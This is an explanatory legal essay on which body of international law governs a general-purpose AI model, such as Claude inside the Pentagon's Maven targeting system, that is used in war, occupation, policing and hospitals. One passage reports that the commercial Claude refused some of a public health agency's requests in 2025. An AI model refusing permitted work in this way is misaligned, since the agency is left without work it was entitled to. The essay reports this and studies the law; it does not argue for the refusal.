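# Which law governs a general-purpose AI model used both in combat and in civilian life

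## The two bodies of law and a model with many uses

Two bodies of international law limit what states may do to people. Humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight and protects those who take no part in the fighting. Human rights law, made up of treaties and customary rules, binds states in how they treat people within their jurisdiction, in peace and in war. Most of the core treaties in both fields date from between 1949 and 1977, when air forces, police departments and hospitals had little equipment in common.

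AI models now fall under both bodies of law. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many products, so the same model may help officers choose targets and help a public health agency with its work. Lawyers disagree about how the two bodies of law should apply to such a model. Part of the disagreement is about how far human rights law still applies once a war has begun, a question much older than AI.

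### Reported uses in war and in civilian life

The best-documented example is Claude, a general-purpose language model and the main commercial product of the US company Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, sets out undisputed facts about its government use. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used "Claude Gov", a set of dedicated models for national security customers, since March 2025. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version.

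On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began striking Iran. Within days the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Fortune (2026), that the US military had used Claude in the attack. The Washington Post's report, whose opening appears in The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), cited three people familiar with the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. They said that Maven was using classified satellite and surveillance data to provide real-time targeting and prioritize targets. Two of them said that Claude, paired with Maven, had come into daily use across most of the military. Reece (2026) quotes a further passage in which two of the Post's sources said that "Maven, powered by Claude" had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance.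 American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

These details about Claude come from anonymous sources. On the record, officials have said a good deal about Maven but very little about the model inside it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, spoke only of "a variety of advanced AI tools" and added, in remarks DefenseScoop published, that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. The nearest thing to official confirmation came from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said in March that it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving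 to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

Claude's role in Maven is harder to establish, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautions that the details of Maven's use in Iran are unclear. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) disagrees, calling Claude an add-on and noting that the parts of Maven that fuse data and assess damage predate large language models. It cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who says Claude helps other modules work together and does not itself recommend targets. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. If an analyst types a request for the most important missile batteries and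 gets back a ranked list, the language model has helped produce the list, even if other software found the batteries.

Commercial face recognition is simpler, since it does only one task, but armies and police both use it. Clearview AI built its database by collecting pictures of faces from the internet, a practice that data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France, Germany and Austria, among others, found unlawful. Privacy International's *On the Applicable Legal Frameworks and Regulatory Gaps* recounts that the company then offered its service free to Ukraine's defence ministry. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, notes that Clearview is also reportedly working closely with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

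Corsight AI, a company in Tel Aviv, sells face recognition for airports, tourism and public safety. The New York Times, as quoted by Privacy International, reported that Israeli soldiers entering Gaza carried cameras with the technology, and that checkpoint cameras on roads out of areas of heavy fighting scanned Palestinians' faces. Privacy International argues that this history helps sell such products elsewhere, because vendors can advertise them as tested in real conditions. It does not trace a particular version of the software from Gaza to a particular police force.

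### When humanitarian law applies, and what it requires

Humanitarian law applies only where there is an armed conflict, and whether there is one depends on the facts. A government cannot avoid the law by refusing to call the fighting a war. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which all states have ratified, cover two kinds of conflict. The first, international armed conflict, exists when one state uses armed force against another, and the strikes on Iran are a clear example. The law of international conflict also covers one state's occupation of another's territory, even if nobody resists.

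A non-international armed conflict is fighting between a government and an organised armed group, or between such groups. The threshold is higher than for a conflict between states. In the *Tadić* case of 1995, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required "protracted armed violence", and judges since then have looked at how intense the violence is and how well organised the group is. Riots and isolated attacks do not meet this threshold, so they are a matter for the police and human rights law.

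Even in a country where there is an armed conflict, humanitarian law governs an act only if the act is linked to the conflict. Lawyers call this link a nexus. A soldier who kills a business rival in a war zone has committed murder, but probably not a war crime. In *Kunarac* (2002), the same tribunal's appeal judges asked whether the conflict had played a substantial part in the offender's ability or decision to commit the crime, the way it was committed or its purpose. They were defining war crimes, and no treaty gives a general test for other acts, such as processing data. The link still matters for a model with many uses, because a defence ministry at war may run the same model on its target lists and its cleaning invoices, and only the target lists have an obvious link to the fighting.

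Once humanitarian law applies, three rules govern the conduct of hostilities, meaning the use of force against an enemy in an armed conflict. The rules appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977. Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to that treaty, but the core of the rules is also customary law, which binds every state.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct their operations only against fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. When software labels a person a fighter or a building a command post, its output is an answer to a legal question, even if its designers did not see it that way.

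Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Judges ask what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information available at the time, so the number of civilians a strike actually killed does not by itself determine whether it was lawful.

The rule of precautions requires those who plan an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva, argues that a military which chooses an AI-enabled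 method for its speed cannot then use lack of time to excuse inadequate checks. No court has yet ruled on that argument in an AI case, but it fits the purpose of the rule, since otherwise an army could reduce its duties by buying faster software.

On the first day of the campaign, a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and a preliminary US assessment found that American intelligence maps did not show its conversion to civilian use. Klare reports that AI's role is unclear, and that officials told The New York Times that human error was more likely than a fault in new technology. The people who planned the attack had a duty to verify the target, which meant doing what was feasible to find out what the building was. It makes little difference to that duty whether an old map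 or a new model put the school on the list.

### What human rights law requires

Human rights law requires jurisdiction, a link between the state and the person, but it does not require an armed conflict. The term "jurisdiction" appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty, and in the regional conventions for Europe and the Americas. A state generally has jurisdiction over people on its own territory, but its jurisdiction over people abroad has long been disputed.

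A state must respect the rights of people within its jurisdiction, so its soldiers, police and officials must not violate those rights. It must also protect those rights by taking reasonable steps against abuse by others, including companies. Privacy International's summary adds a duty to fulfil rights, which requires states to provide such things as health care.

Some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions. Others can be limited. A state may interfere with privacy if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. Human Rights Watch applies this test to data that moves from civilian to military settings and concludes that a state must not use data outside the stated aim for which it, or a company, collected it. For the right to life, the Covenant instead forbids "arbitrary" killing, which makes lethal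 force a last resort in law enforcement, the use of state power to keep order.

The word "proportionate" means different things in the two bodies of law. In humanitarian law, the test compares harm to bystanders with military advantage, and the enemy fighter's life does not count. In human rights law, the test is whether the state has done more to a particular person than its aim required, and the target's life counts as much as anyone's. A software team told to "check proportionality" would need to know which test its client meant.

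Many human rights treaties let states derogate from, or formally suspend, some of their duties in war or emergency. War alone does not suspend any duties under these treaties' derogation clauses; the state must derogate. Under the Covenant, the emergency must threaten the life of the nation, the government must officially proclaim it and notify the other parties, and the measures may go no further than the situation strictly requires. States can derogate from the rights to privacy and liberty but not from the right to life or the ban on torture, although the European Convention on Human Rights allows derogation from the right to life for deaths from lawful acts of war. The African Charter has no derogation clause.

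Humanitarian law binds organised armed groups as well as states, while human rights treaties bind states. As Privacy International points out, humanitarian law treaties never mention a right to privacy or data protection, and how those rights apply in armed conflict is controversial. A military database of faces may therefore raise detailed questions under human rights law but only indirect ones under humanitarian law.

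### Model, system and use

Distinguishing the model, the system and the use helps to determine which rules apply. The model is the trained software, such as Claude. An AI system is a working product that developers build on a model, with its data, interface and instructions. A use is what somebody does with the system on a particular occasion.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, gives enough detail to distinguish Maven from the models it uses. The system is Maven itself, a map-based display. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Maven includes computer-vision models, unrelated to Claude, that find possible targets in live drone video and mark them with a yellow box. Palantir software connects Maven to a language model, which was Claude. The language model seems to let people ask questions in ordinary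 language and let the software look for patterns across thousands of separate detections. A single unnamed intelligence official told the journalist Katrina Manson, for a book, that such models brought a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

One system can serve very different uses. Maven can produce target lists, and its language-model tools also help staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among the functions that Maven now supports.

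The model can change while the system and its uses stay the same. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary in charge of research, said that all Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes this along with his remark that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. If Michael is right, officers went on doing the same work with another company's model, and nothing changed for the people being bombed. A legal rule specific to Claude would have stopped covering that work on the day of the switch.

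Differences between versions of a model still matter as facts. The commercial version of Claude refused some of the health agency's requests in 2025, until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that scores the risk of each request but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the limits on military use were purely contractual and that the company could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. So the state holds most of the facts the law depends on: who acted on an output, where, and what link the act had to a conflict.

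Lawyers on all sides start from the premise that the law applies regardless of the technology used. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) describes the prevailing consensus among states that distinction, proportionality and precautions apply whether a person or an AI-enabled system carries out the conduct, and that human rights law also continues to apply. It cites a draft text from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, under which humanitarian law places obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, not on machines. Although the text is only a draft and covers weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, a narrower subject than Maven, its position on who bears legal obligations is one that international lawyers already accept.

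The official account describes Maven as a decision-support system, one that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally takes. The person's role in such a decision may be small. According to +972 Magazine reporting cited by Human Rights Watch, Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had nominated as a suspected militant, and often confirmed only that the target was male. If that is accurate, the software did nearly all of the selection. The legal duty to verify still rested with the officers and the state they served, because it could not fall on anyone else.

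A lawyer can therefore say which rules govern each act that people do with the model, such as licensing it, loading personal data into it, asking it for a list, or approving a name on that list. The broader question of which law governs the model has no good answer as it stands.

### One state, one model, four uses

An invented case illustrates the differences. A state is at war with its neighbour and occupies part of the neighbour's territory, while life in the state's own cities goes on much as before. The state licenses one general-purpose model, and four of its agencies build systems on it.

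1. During active fighting, the army uses the model to rank suspected fighters as possible targets, and an officer decides whom to attack.
2. In the occupied territory, the military administration uses it to screen residents and pick out those whom it may detain as security threats.
3. At home, the police use it to flag suspects for investigation and arrest.
4. In a civilian hospital, doctors use it to sort patients by how urgently they need treatment.

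To an engineer, these tasks are nearly the same. In each, the model reads records about people and ranks their names. The same mistakes occur too. A stale record or a confusion between two people with similar names can put anyone too high or too low on the list. The consequences for that person range from a long wait to death.

Humanitarian law clearly covers the ranking of fighters. It also covers the screening of residents, because occupation is enough for it to apply, even in a town that has seen no fighting for months. The police at home work under human rights law, and humanitarian law applies only when a case is linked to the war. Hospital patients have rights to health, privacy and equal treatment. If ambulances bring in wounded enemy soldiers, humanitarian law also applies and allows only medical reasons to decide who is treated first, so using a model that had learned to put its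 own side's patients first would breach it.

It is harder to settle what human rights law adds on the battlefield and in the occupied town, and whether the four uses should be sorted this way at all. One view gives humanitarian law priority in armed conflict as the *lex specialis*, the more specific law, which either overrides the more general law or guides its interpretation. Concurrent application holds that both bodies of law apply to the same conduct at the same time, so the state must satisfy both. Under the context-based approach, which body of law leads depends on whether the activity is fighting or policing. A fourth view starts from the technology and calls for one set of rules for AI, whether a soldier, a police officer or a doctor is using it.

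## The view that humanitarian law takes priority as the special law

Under the old maxim of *lex specialis*, when two valid legal rules cover the same situation, lawyers follow the more specific one. For example, if a city allows parking on its streets but forbids it outside the fire station, the ban applies there. Many lawyers apply the maxim by treating humanitarian law as the special law of war and human rights law as the general law. They disagree about whether human rights law then stops applying altogether or yields only on particular points.

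### The case for priority

States wrote humanitarian law for war, in great detail. The Third Geneva Convention has 143 articles on prisoners of war alone, including rules on their pay and canteens. Apart from its provisions on the death penalty and genocide, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has little on killing beyond a ban on "arbitrarily" depriving anyone of life, and it does not explain what that means in battle. A commander deciding whether to bomb a bridge can therefore get much more usable instructions from humanitarian law's rules on military objectives and precautions than from the Covenant.

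Soldiers also need one clear standard, because they act under pressure, often alongside allies, and most are not lawyers. Hathaway, Crootof and colleagues (2012), in *Which Law Governs During Armed Conflict?*, argue against letting humanitarian law displace human rights law completely, but they grant that the idea has "the virtue of simplicity". An officer would need to know only whether there was an armed conflict. Engineers building a targeting system would also find one legal test easier to implement and check than two.

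Defenders of priority also argue from consent. Governments bargained over how much killing and detention the law of war would allow, and these defenders think judges should not reopen that bargain using treaties written for other purposes. Hathaway and colleagues recount that the United States made this argument in 1984, while states were drafting the UN Convention against Torture, saying the convention "was never intended to apply to armed conflicts". But states also agreed to human rights treaties that provide for war. The European Convention on Human Rights has a derogation clause for wartime, which would be pointless if war suspended the treaty automatically. Just Security's *The Interface of IHL and IHR* also points out that humanitarian treaties leave room for human rights norms, for instance in Articles 72 and 75 of Additional Protocol I.

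The best argument for priority is about killing enemy fighters. Humanitarian law restrains states, but *International Law Governing Armed Conflict* says it also aims to "license" what they do in war. In a war between states, a soldier who kills an enemy soldier within the rules is immune from prosecution for it, even if the enemy was asleep and no threat to anyone at that moment. Under the ordinary human rights test, the soldier would have to consider whether an arrest was possible, and much of normal combat would be unlawful on both sides from the first shot. Defenders of priority doubt that such a law would protect anyone, because a commander who already breaks it by attacking has less reason to attack carefully.

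The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a formal role under the Geneva Conventions, considers humanitarian law the *lex specialis* for judging force against lawful targets in international armed conflicts, but notes that lawyers still disagree about targeting and detention in non-international conflicts. The argument that humanitarian law takes priority because it is more detailed is also weaker in those conflicts, since it has far fewer rules for wars against armed groups.

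### What the International Court of Justice said

The modern debate began in 1994, when the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some states argued that using them would violate the right to life in the Covenant. Others replied, according to the ICJ (1996), that the Covenant never mentions war or weapons and was meant to protect people in peacetime.

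In paragraph 25 of *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the ICJ held that the protection of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights "does not cease in times of war" unless a state derogates, and that no state may derogate from the right to life. But the Court left the test for an "arbitrary" killing in hostilities to "the applicable *lex specialis*", the law of armed conflict. If humanitarian law permits a soldier to kill an enemy fighter, the killing is not arbitrary under the Covenant.

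Both sides quote this paragraph. Defenders of priority can point to its last sentence, where the judges said that only the law of armed conflict, and not the Covenant's own terms, could settle whether a particular wartime killing was arbitrary. Their opponents reply that the human rights rule still applies and that humanitarian law merely supplies its content. The paragraph addresses only the right to life and the meaning of "arbitrary", and does not discuss privacy or detention.

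In its discussion of environmental treaties five paragraphs later, however, the ICJ held that states must take the environment into account when they assess whether an attack is necessary and proportionate. So law from outside humanitarian law helps define a test that armies apply in war. Environmental law is not human rights law, but the passage is hard to reconcile with a general theory that only humanitarian law applies in war.

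The ICJ returned to the subject in *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall* (2004), an advisory opinion on the barrier Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. In paragraph 106, the judges said that some rights may belong only to humanitarian law, some only to human rights law, and others to both. To answer the question before them, they would consider both human rights law and, "as *lex specialis*, international humanitarian law".

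This three-way sorting is of limited help because the judges did not say which rights belong in which group. A prisoner of war's pay is presumably a matter for humanitarian law alone, and the right to marry for human rights law alone. Life and liberty must be in the shared group, where nearly all the disputes are, and the paragraph's only guidance on that group is the phrase "as *lex specialis*".

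Lawyers have understood the phrase in different ways. Moreno-Lax, in *Systematising Systemic Integration*, describes a working paper by Françoise Hampson and Ibrahim Salama, who took the Court to mean that human rights bodies should interpret human rights in the light of humanitarian law, not set them aside. Hampson later added that this still seems to give humanitarian law priority wherever both apply. *Making logical sense of the interaction* similarly takes the two opinions to mean that, without a derogation, human rights rules still apply in war but humanitarian rules take priority over them. On both readings human rights law continues to apply, so anyone who argues that humanitarian law displaces it completely has to disagree with the Court, although advisory opinions do not bind states.

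### Three versions of *lex specialis*

Milanovic (2014), in *The Lost Origins of Lex Specialis*, found that scholars generally began to use the term "lex specialis" for the relationship between humanitarian law and human rights law only after the 1996 opinion. The idea behind the term is older. Moreno-Lax writes that until the 1970s the predominant view was that only humanitarian law applied in wartime. Milanovic's finding undermines any claim that the label has a long tradition, but it does not affect the arguments about precision, consent and killing.

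Milanovic also showed that lawyers use the same label for three different principles, which rest on different rationales and lead to different results. Linderfalk (2023) describes them in *Neither Fish, Nor Fowl*. The first settles conflicts between whole categories of rules, the second settles conflicts between particular rules case by case, and the third guides interpretation so that no conflict arises. He thinks lawyers choose among these according to their idea of what a legal system is, whereas Milanovic traces the choice to a debate between human rights enthusiasts and sceptics.

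The invented state from the previous section shows why the choice matters. Its army uses a general-purpose model to rank suspected fighters as possible targets (use 1), and its military administration uses the same model to screen residents of occupied territory for detention (use 2).

On one version of this view, humanitarian law displaces the whole body of human rights law. For use 1, the officer applies distinction, proportionality and precautions, and human rights law adds nothing. For use 2, the administration looks only to the law of occupation. The Fourth Geneva Convention lets the administration intern residents for imperative reasons of security, and gives them an appeal and periodic review. It also requires respect for their persons, honour and family rights, but it has no rules on scanning faces or on how long the administration may keep the scans. Just Security explains that lawyers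 who take this view treat gaps in humanitarian law as deliberate and do not fill them from other law. The administration could therefore scan every resident, as long as it broke no rule of humanitarian law.

**Resolution of a particular conflict.** In this version, the special rule prevails only where two rules conflict. Use 1 is a clear case. Humanitarian law lets the army kill a fighter whom human rights law would require it to arrest if it could, so the humanitarian rule prevails on that point. Any human rights rule about the personal data behind the ranking still applies, because no humanitarian rule contradicts it. In use 2, the Geneva procedure for reviewing detention might prevail over the Covenant's right to go before a court, but the residents' rights to privacy and equal treatment would still apply. The result on detention is uncertain. Moreno-Lax cites writers, including Heike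 Krieger, who would let human rights law prevail where humanitarian law is not in fact the more specific of the two.

**Help with interpretation** is the most natural reading of the 1996 opinion. The officer in use 1 may attack the same people as under the other two versions, but an attack that breaches humanitarian law also violates the right to life. The victims' families may then be able to complain to a human rights body, whereas humanitarian law gives them no comparable procedure. In use 2, a judge would use the Geneva rules to decide whether a detention was "arbitrary" under the Covenant. As Moreno-Lax reports, Milanovic accepts that applying both rules has a drawback, because judges may have to "read down" one to make room for the other. Interpretation also works best with flexible words such as "arbitrary".

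The three versions nearly agree on whom the army may kill but differ considerably on how it may treat the people it screens. The European Court of Human Rights has declined to adopt the *lex specialis* label.

### The positions of the United States and Israel

The United States has changed its wording several times, and Hathaway and colleagues trace the early shifts. In 1970 it supported UN resolutions calling for respect for human rights in armed conflict, but in 1984 it wanted the torture convention not to apply in war. It attached no similar disclaimer when it joined the Covenant in 1992, perhaps because it did not expect the Covenant to apply abroad. The question became urgent after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2006 John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser, told the UN Committee against Torture that the law of armed conflict governed US detention operations as "the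 *lex specialis* applicable to those operations".

The Obama administration softened this position. Bellinger's successor, Harold Koh, promised in 2010 that the government would follow "all applicable law, including the laws of war", and the Constitution and laws of the United States. Hathaway and colleagues note that he did not say whether human rights law or humanitarian law governs during armed conflict. In its 2011 report to the UN Human Rights Committee, the government accepted that war does not suspend the Covenant on matters within the Covenant's scope.

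The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015, is closer to Bellinger's position. Just Security's *Assessing the DoD Law of War Manual's Approach to Treaties* notes that the Manual emphasises law-of-war rules as the *lex specialis* in relation to human rights treaties. The Manual uses the principle to resolve apparent conflicts, and treats the law of war as the controlling law for the conduct of hostilities and the protection of war victims. A U.S. Army and Marine Corps field manual describes the Pentagon's Manual as the department's authoritative statement on the law of war. The section introducing the law of armed conflict, reproduced in the U.S. Army's *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict*, is headed "Lex specialis" and defines that law to include occupation, so a US officer running a programme like use 2 would start from humanitarian law too.

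This is a strong form of priority but not complete displacement, because a government that resolves "apparent conflicts" between two sets of rules has conceded that both may apply.

Israel has come closer to the full version of this view. In a statement quoted in the 2004 opinion, it said that humanitarian law was the protection granted in a conflict such as the one in the West Bank and Gaza, whereas human rights treaties were meant to protect citizens from their own government in peacetime. It also disputed that the Fourth Geneva Convention applied to the territory as a matter of law, though it said it generally followed the Convention's humanitarian provisions. The ICJ rejected both positions, which together would have left residents with only the treaty protections that Israel chose to observe.

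Israel later took a milder position in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Committee, where it acknowledged a profound connection between the two bodies of law and some possible convergence, but maintained that they remained distinct and applied in different circumstances. Both governments have also argued that the Covenant does not bind them outside their own territory. This argument concerns jurisdiction, so a state could win it even if a court rejected its entire argument about *lex specialis*.

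### A special law for a general tool

The maxim is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because "special" describes a relationship between rules. A study group of the International Law Commission, the UN body that works to develop and codify international law, described the maxim as a way of dealing with two valid and applicable rules that treat "the same subject-matter differently". A killing or a detention is a subject matter in this sense, but a language model is not, so a lawyer cannot use the maxim to decide which law is special for Claude without first identifying a subject matter that both laws address.

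Even for one use of the model, which law is more specific can depend on which facts a lawyer considers. Moreno-Lax calls specificity "volatile" because it may depend on how close an event is to the battlefield or on which category a person falls into. A resident on the military administration's list is a "protected person" under the Fourth Geneva Convention and also part of the "everyone" whom human rights treaties protect. In an earlier article, *A norm conflict perspective* (2010), Milanovic called *lex specialis* at best a fairly limited tool for avoiding conflicts between particular rules, and useless for describing the relationship between the two bodies of law as a whole. He also warned that some conflicts cannot be resolved by any technique lawyers have.

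The simplest version of displacement is also too broad. If humanitarian law replaced human rights law in everything a state at war does, police suspects and hospital patients in the invented state would lose their rights because of fighting at the border. Defenders avoid this result by confining displacement to acts linked to the conflict. That makes the rule somewhat harder to apply than promised, because an officer has to decide whether an act is linked to the conflict as well as whether there is a war.

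The start of a war raises a similar difficulty. Planners had presumably drawn up much of the American target list for Iran before the first strike, so if war replaces one body of law with another, lawyers need to know exactly when the change happens. They argued about this after a US strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020. Opinio Juris' *The Soleimani Case and the Last Nail in the Lex Specialis Coffin* (2020) agrees with the scholar Aurel Sari that humanitarian law will usually apply before the first strike, from the moment forces cross a border with hostile intent. Even by then, software that ranks targets may have been running for months.

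The priority of humanitarian law in use 1 also does little to determine which law governs what came before or after. If a company trained the model in peacetime on photographs and messages from people in many countries, humanitarian law did not generally govern that training, so it could not take priority. The same is mostly true of the purchase, although humanitarian law does impose some peacetime duties, such as the weapons review that Additional Protocol I requires of its parties. If the military administration later passes its list of residents to the police at home, the police need a basis in the law that governs policing to justify an ordinary criminal investigation, because they cannot rely on the law of occupation.

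Defenders of priority can reply well to much of this by saying that their claim is about conduct in war, not tools. Armies and hospitals both use lorries, radios and spreadsheets, and nobody thinks a lorry needs a single governing body of law. An officer approving a name on a target list can still give humanitarian law priority, whatever software produced the list. Defenders can also accept that human rights law governs the model's training and later police work without giving up their claim about the attack.

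That reply works for use 1, where humanitarian law has detailed rules and the human rights test fits badly. It works less well for use 2. A gap is deliberate only if states considered the problem and chose to leave armies free, and the drafters of 1949 could not have considered face recognition. Humanitarian law also contains the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899 and keeps people under the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases the treaties do not cover. A defender of priority can still say that states should negotiate new rules for wartime data if they want them. But until they do, the lack of a rule in the Geneva Conventions is weak evidence that states meant to let an occupier scan anyone it chooses.

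## The view that both bodies of law apply at once

Under concurrent application, humanitarian law applies in war alongside a state's existing human rights duties, which continue unless the state formally derogates from them or a particular rule has to give way to humanitarian law. For example, the Geneva Conventions have no rule on face scanning, but the right to privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights still limits whom an occupier may scan. The International Court of Justice, the European Court of Human Rights and the UN Human Rights Committee all now hold some version of this view.

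### Why war does not suspend the treaties

Supporters of this view rely first on the treaties' derogation clauses. A government that wants more freedom to collect facial data during a war can lawfully get it by derogating from the right to privacy and defending that decision. Under Article 15 of the European Convention, it would have to tell the Council of Europe which measures it had taken and why, and report when they ended. If it does not derogate, it is hard to see why the war alone should give it the same freedom.

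Governments seldom derogate from the treaty for wars abroad. *Not Afraid of International Humanitarian Law Anymore* (Nakashidze, 2025) reports the European Court's explanation that they may have thought they had no jurisdiction there. A state that believes this has no reason to derogate, which weakens any inference from its failure to do so. But the explanation does not support the idea that war suspends the treaty.

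The other main argument is that human rights law gives people a way to complain outside the state, which humanitarian law does not. Suppose the military administration in the invented state detains a man because its model confused him with someone who has a similar name. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, the occupier sets up the body that reviews his case, and no humanitarian treaty lets him take the occupier to an international court. Under several human rights treaties, he can complain to a court or committee outside the state if the state has accepted the procedure. If human rights law stopped applying in war, he would lose that option when the state was detaining the most people.

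### The International Court of Justice since 2005

The ICJ first applied both bodies of law together in a binding judgment in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Uganda. The judges quoted their 2004 division of rights into three categories but left out the sentence calling humanitarian law the *lex specialis*, and concluded that both branches "would have to be taken into consideration". The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces the main passages of the judgment.

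The ICJ then applied both bodies of law. Ugandan and Rwandan forces had shelled each other in the city of Kisangani for six days, and a UN mission counted more than 760 civilian dead. The court found that Ugandan troops had killed and tortured civilians, failed to distinguish civilian from military targets and trained child soldiers. For this conduct it listed breaches of the Fourth Geneva Convention and Additional Protocol I alongside breaches of the Covenant, the African Charter and the Convention on the Rights of the Child. It did not ask which law was more specific. It hardly needed to, because humanitarian law forbids torture and indiscriminate shelling as firmly as human rights law does.

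Two recent advisory opinions extend this approach to long occupations. In one of them, the *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* on Israel's policies in the occupied Palestinian territory, the judges of the International Court of Justice repeated that human rights protection continues during armed conflict and added that it also continues during occupation. They again did not mention *lex specialis*. They also held that the convention against racial discrimination binds Israel wherever it exercises jurisdiction abroad, which would matter for a checkpoint system that scans only one population or misidentifies its members more often than other people.

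In *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025), which concerned aid and the work of UN agencies, the judges of the International Court of Justice wrote that human rights "apply alongside" the duties of an occupying power. Their examples include the rights to life, liberty and freedom of movement. Privacy is not among them, but the list is open-ended and the judges were considering human rights only as far as they bore on the UN's work. They also found that human rights law increases Israel's own duties towards people to the same degree that Israel reduces the capacity of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestine refugees, to secure their basic rights.

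The International Court of Justice also explained in its 2025 opinion that when fighting breaks out in occupied territory, the occupier must comply with both the law of occupation and the rules on hostilities, although intense fighting may affect what some occupation duties require in practice. Armies therefore already have to follow two sets of rules at once within humanitarian law itself, which is relevant to the argument that soldiers need a single standard.

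The ICJ has never announced that it was giving up *lex specialis*, but over twenty years it has issued three major decisions without using the phrase. It apparently does not need the phrase to deal with occupation or plain atrocities. None of the three decisions depended on whether an army may kill an enemy fighter, the problem for which the judges first used the phrase in 1996.

### General Comment 36

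The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, addressed that problem in its General Comment 36, on the right to life. General comments do not bind states, but courts cite them, and the ICJ relied on this one in 2025. Paragraph 64 first states that the right to life continues to apply in armed conflict, including in the conduct of hostilities. Opinio Juris' *The Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36* (2019) treats that sentence as restating a point international lawyers had already settled. The Committee then calls the two bodies of law "complementary, not mutually exclusive".

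The Committee's position on killing is close to the 1996 opinion. It considers lethal force complying with humanitarian law "and other applicable international law norms" to be, in general, not arbitrary. In its view, attacks that endanger civilians in breach of humanitarian law, including through failures of precaution or proportionality, also violate the Covenant. The ICJ was slightly more cautious in 2025, saying that such practices "may amount to" arbitrary killing.

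The words about "other applicable" norms matter because of paragraph 70, where the Committee writes that a state committing aggression violates the right to life if its aggression causes deaths. A strike on a lawful target that harms no civilians could then breach the Covenant because the war was illegal. Humanitarian law takes no account of who started a war, so that soldiers on both sides have the same reason to obey it. The European Court did not address this question in 2025 because neither Ukraine nor the Netherlands had raised it. The Human Rights Law Centre, which intervened in that case, had warned that addressing it would require judges to decide who was the aggressor, sometimes on disputed facts.

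For software that ranks targets, the most demanding part of paragraph 64 concerns disclosure. States should in general disclose their criteria for lethal attacks, including the legal basis for specific attacks, how they identify military targets and fighters, and whether they considered less harmful alternatives. They must also investigate suspected violations. Humanitarian law has no comparable general duty to explain targeting to the public. A government that fully followed the Committee's text would have to describe what part a model played in putting people on a target list. Few governments have come close to doing so, and they can rely on the words "in general" to withhold information on grounds of military secrecy.

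### The European Court and flight MH17

The European Court was slower to apply both bodies of law at once. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), on the 2008 war, it developed a method for the period of occupation after the fighting. For each right that Georgia said Russia had violated, the judges compared the Convention with the matching rules of humanitarian law and asked whether the two conflicted. Nakashidze calls this the Court's first methodology for applying both together, and notes that the judges found no conflict on any of the rights. The judges did not apply the method to the fighting itself, which they held was outside Russia's jurisdiction.

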